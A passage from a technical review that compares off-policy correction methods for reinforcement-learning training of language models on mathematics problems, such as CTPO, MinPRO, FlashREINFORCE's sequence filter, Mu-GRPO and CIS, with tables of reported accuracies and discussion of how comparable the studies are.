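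Zhang and colleagues tested CTPO on mathematics problems for which the model could write and run Python code. On Qwen3-14B, CTPO averaged 58.8% over four competitions, compared with 55.5% for GSPO and 54.6% for GRPO. With fixed clipping limits, CTPO averaged only 55.7%, so nearly all of its lead over GSPO came from widening the limits for later tokens. About three quarters of the gain from the wider limits came from AIME 2025, where they raised accuracy from 55.5% to 65.0%. On HMMT 2025, another of the four, GRPO scored higher than CTPO (51.5% compared with 48.0%).

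### MinPRO's smallest earlier ratio

Lei and colleagues agree that the prefix ratio is the right correction for the history but consider the product too unstable to use. Their method from January 2026, Minimum Prefix Ratio (MinPRO), replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

weight on token t = min(ρ_1, …, ρ_t−1) × ρ_t, clipped to between 0 and 5

MinPRO treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. A two-token response has only one earlier ratio, so MinPRO matches the prefix ratio and likewise provides no signal for the opening.

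On longer responses, the smallest earlier ratio and the full prefix ratio differ greatly. After ten tokens of the running example, the smallest earlier ratio is almost certainly 0.4, and it stays there. Every later token is weighted by 0.4 times its own ratio, while the median prefix ratio at token 100 is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a mild mismatch of χ² = 0.001, the smallest of 10,000 ratios is about 0.89, but their product is typically about 0.007. MinPRO therefore largely ignores small differences that accumulate, but it responds to isolated large ones. After a single token with ratio 0.01, every later token's weight is at most 1% of its own ratio, even if other ratios in the prefix would have offset the small one.

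Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. They held each batch back before using it. In their stalest comparison of different methods, the data were 64 to 79 updates old. On Qwen3-8B-Base, they also tried other ways of summarising the ratios:

| Weight | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Smallest earlier ratio × token ratio (MinPRO) | 58.3% |
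| Geometric mean of ratios up to the token | 57.3% |
| Token ratio alone (CISPO) | 56.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios up to the token | 54.0% |
| Exact prefix ratio | 52.7% |

All five used the same clipping limits. Using the exact prefix ratio scored 3.9 points lower than ignoring the history. Lei and colleagues attribute this to extreme ratios, especially towards the end of a response. Most prefix ratios on long, stale responses should be close to zero, so the late tokens would contribute little to training.

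This seems to contradict CTPO's results, but the two papers tested different algorithms on different data. CTPO used shorter responses and widened its limits for later tokens. It also removed the gradient of some clipped tokens, while the five methods in the table only limited the weight.

MinPRO's advantage over GSPO depended on how stale the data was. With nearly fresh data, MinPRO averaged 59.3% and GSPO 59.2%. With data 64 to 79 updates old, GSPO fell to 48.2%, while MinPRO lost only one point. With data 256 to 271 updates old, MinPRO still reached 57.2%. These figures come from the checkpoint in each run that scored best on the test problems themselves, which inflates all the methods' scores and can hide a later collapse.

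### Rejecting whole responses

Trust Region Masking (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual token ratios. It computes the KL divergence between the two policies over the full vocabulary at each position, and discards the whole response if the divergence at any position exceeds a threshold.

A threshold on the maximum reliably catches an isolated error, but it also rejects longer responses more often. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the method rejects about 1% of 100-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses.

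Hu and colleagues therefore use an average in FlashREINFORCE. Let p be β's probability for the recorded token and q be π's. Their filter treats each position as a choice between that token and everything else, and calculates

d_t = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It rejects a response if the mean of d_t exceeds a threshold δ. The calculation needs only the probabilities that the token ratio already uses. It can miss changes among the other tokens, because d_t is never larger than the KL divergence over the full vocabulary.

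Averaging removes the penalty for length but dilutes isolated errors. For example, a token with probability 0.4 under the sampler and 0.01 under the trainer, like the outliers reported for LongCat-Next, has a d_t of about 1.2. This adds 0.0012 to the mean of a 1,000-token response and 0.00012 to that of a 10,000-token response. Hu and colleagues' thresholds range from 0.001 to 0.05, so many settings would let this token through.

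The filter's theoretical motivation is also weaker than its name, Sequence Trust Region, suggests. Hu and colleagues start from a bound in which the error grows with the total drift over a response, but the filter limits only the average drift per token. With δ = 0.005, an 8,192-token response could accumulate 41 nats of divergence and still pass. In their long run, the average was about 0.0007 per token near update 5,000. Over 8,192 tokens, this adds up to 5.5 nats, or a typical whole-response ratio of about 1 in 250. Accepted responses can therefore have histories that π would rarely generate. Hu and colleagues describe the filter as a practical choice guided by the theory.

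### FlashREINFORCE with and without its filter

FlashREINFORCE generates one response per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. It uses each batch for one update and gives every response equal total weight, whatever its length. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way for 6,000 updates, on responses about four updates old. A second run used the same token ratios but no filter. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

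| Update (approximate) | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| 2,000 | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| 3,100 | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| 4,000 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| 5,900 | 33.7% | 30.6% |

Without the filter, training stopped improving after about 4,000 updates but did not collapse. The filtered run was ahead at all seven evaluations after update 5,000, by 1.9 points on average. The final gap, 3.1 points, was the largest. In a related experiment with the same model, accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points between checkpoints, so the lead is probably real but smaller than 3.1 points. The filter reduced the measured drift only slightly, from 0.00074 to 0.00067 per token near update 5,000.

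With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and data about eight updates old, the filter's benefit was less clear. After 1,000 updates, accuracy on three tests averaged 64.0% without the filter and 66.5% with δ = 0.01. A run with a stricter threshold of 0.001 averaged 64.7%, but it also used routing replay, so the effect of the threshold alone is unknown.

Applying the same test to individual tokens worked much worse than applying it to whole responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with δ = 0.001, filtering whole responses kept training stable for 2,160 updates. When Hu and colleagues instead removed only the tokens above the threshold, training collapsed by update 1,237. Accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition fell from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%, and entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6. Removing a token's gradient does not change the text that later tokens depend on, which may explain the difference.

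Besides its filter, FlashREINFORCE benefits from weighting responses equally and collecting new responses for each update. When Hu and colleagues weighted responses by length instead, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and 45% of responses reached the length limit. With the same ratios, filter and number of responses, average accuracy was 28.5% when each update used newly collected responses and 26.8% when four successive updates used one large batch.

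### Tokens that follow an unlikely prefix

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* directly tests whether unlikely histories cause training to collapse. Its experiments used each large batch of responses for 1,024 updates, so the last updates relied on very old data. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early. With limits of 0 and 5, it learned quickly at first, then collapsed.

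Before the collapse, token ratios fell sharply in responses with a negative advantage. The model was repeatedly lowering the probability of the same failed responses. The paper marks a token as a "trigger" if it belongs to such a response and its ratio is below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001. It then compares what happens when training leaves out different tokens:

| Tokens left out of failed responses | Result |
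|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Triggers only | Collapse |
| Other tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

The damage comes from tokens after the triggers, which have ordinary ratios but follow text that π would almost never write. A prefix ratio, unlike a token ratio, would usually suppress the gradients of these later tokens. The triggers do little harm because their tiny ratios already shrink their gradients.

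This is good evidence that the missing history correction can cause a collapse. It also suggests that training may not need the full product of ratios. The paper's method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the single-token ratios, clips them to the range 0 to 5, and drops every negative-advantage response that contains a trigger.

At 1,024 updates per batch, Mu-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on all five models tested, by 4 to 8 points. Compared with GRPO at the usual four updates per batch, it was slightly ahead on three models, 2.5 points ahead on a distilled DeepSeek model, and 2.1 points behind on Qwen3-8B-Base. It also cut total training time by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Most of that saving comes from generating text in a few large batches, since GRPO with equally stale data was about as fast.

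Stale data still lowered scores. With 4,096 updates in total, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% when the system generated new responses four times and 45.7% when it did so once.

### Whole-response corrections for engine mismatch

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues compared whole-response and single-token corrections for the mismatch between the two engines. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens and were at most two model versions old. The figures are average accuracies over five tests and three training runs:

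| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratio, capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token ratio, masked outside 0.5 to 5 | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated token ratio (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |
| Whole-response ratio, capped at 2 | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Whole-response ratio, masked outside 0.5 to 2 | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
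| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |

Capping the whole-response ratio gave nearly the same results as capping the token ratio, so correcting for the history brought no clear benefit here. The GSPO run left the engine mismatch uncorrected, so its row does not test GSPO as a mismatch correction.

CIS, the study's own method, starts from the observation that the same engine error affects likely and unlikely tokens differently.

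Suppose the training engine gives the recorded token probability p, and its odds for the token are three times the sampler's. The token ratio is then p + 3(1 − p), which is 2.8 if p is 0.1 and 1.2 if p is 0.9. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first ratio but not the second, although the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. CIS instead caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), with a small adjustment for rounding when p is close to 1. This limits the odds ratio equally for nearly all tokens.

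CIS had the highest average on all three models, 0.7 to 2.5 points above the best whole-response method or GSPO. Part of that lead may come from tuning. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 2.3 was the best setting in the paper, and the other positive settings scored between 32.5% and 34.1%. When Yu and colleagues capped every token ratio at 1, the average on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to about 9%, and when they added a lower limit to the CIS weights, it fell to 6.0%, both well below the untrained model's 28.9%.

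The Meituan team also reported lower reward with some sequence-level methods when training LongCat-Next. Together with Yu and colleagues' results, this suggests that a theoretically more complete correction does not necessarily produce a better model.

### Results side by side

The table brings together the main comparisons. Scores are average accuracies in percent, and staleness is in model updates unless the table says otherwise.

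| Study and model | Staleness | Longest response | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Not stated | 8,000 tokens | GRPO 43.2, GSPO 47.7, CTPO 51.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Not stated | 8,000 tokens | GRPO 54.6, GSPO 55.5, CTPO 58.8 |
| Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 64 to 79 | 20,480 tokens | GRPO 47.0, GSPO 48.2, CISPO 56.6, M2PO 56.9, MinPRO 58.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | 32 to 47 | 20,480 tokens | GRPO 51.6, GSPO 60.4, CISPO 61.7, M2PO 62.1, MinPRO 62.6 |
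| Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 4 | 8,192 tokens | No filter 30.6, filter 33.7 |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Up to 1,023 | 4,000 tokens, including the prompt | GRPO 41.8, M2PO 46.8, Mu-GRPO 48.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | At most 2 versions | 1,024 tokens | Capped whole-response ratio 69.0, capped token ratio 69.1, CIS 69.9 |

M2PO is a GRPO variant for stale data that masks the tokens contributing most to the variance of the ratios.

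Scores within a row come from the same model, training data and tests, but scores in different rows do not show which method is better. For example, M2PO also appears in the Mu-GRPO experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, where it scored 50.1%. The lower figure doesn't measure the effect of greater staleness, because the training problems and tests also differed.

Even within a row, methods often differ in more than their ratios. CTPO differs from GRPO in both its ratio and its clipping limits, and Mu-GRPO combines wider limits with the rule for dropping responses. Lei and colleagues gave GRPO, GSPO and M2PO their own limits, so only the comparisons with CISPO and the alternative prefix weights isolate MinPRO's change. Hu and colleagues' comparison changes only the filter. Only Yu and colleagues report the spread over several training runs.

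Yu and colleagues' test of the capped and masked whole-response ratios was also easy, because the responses were short and came from a nearly current policy. This keeps the products of token ratios manageable but leaves little mismatch in the earlier tokens to correct. Lei and colleagues tested the exact prefix ratio at 20,480 tokens and with data dozens of updates old, where that mismatch matters more, but they did not test these whole-response ratios there.
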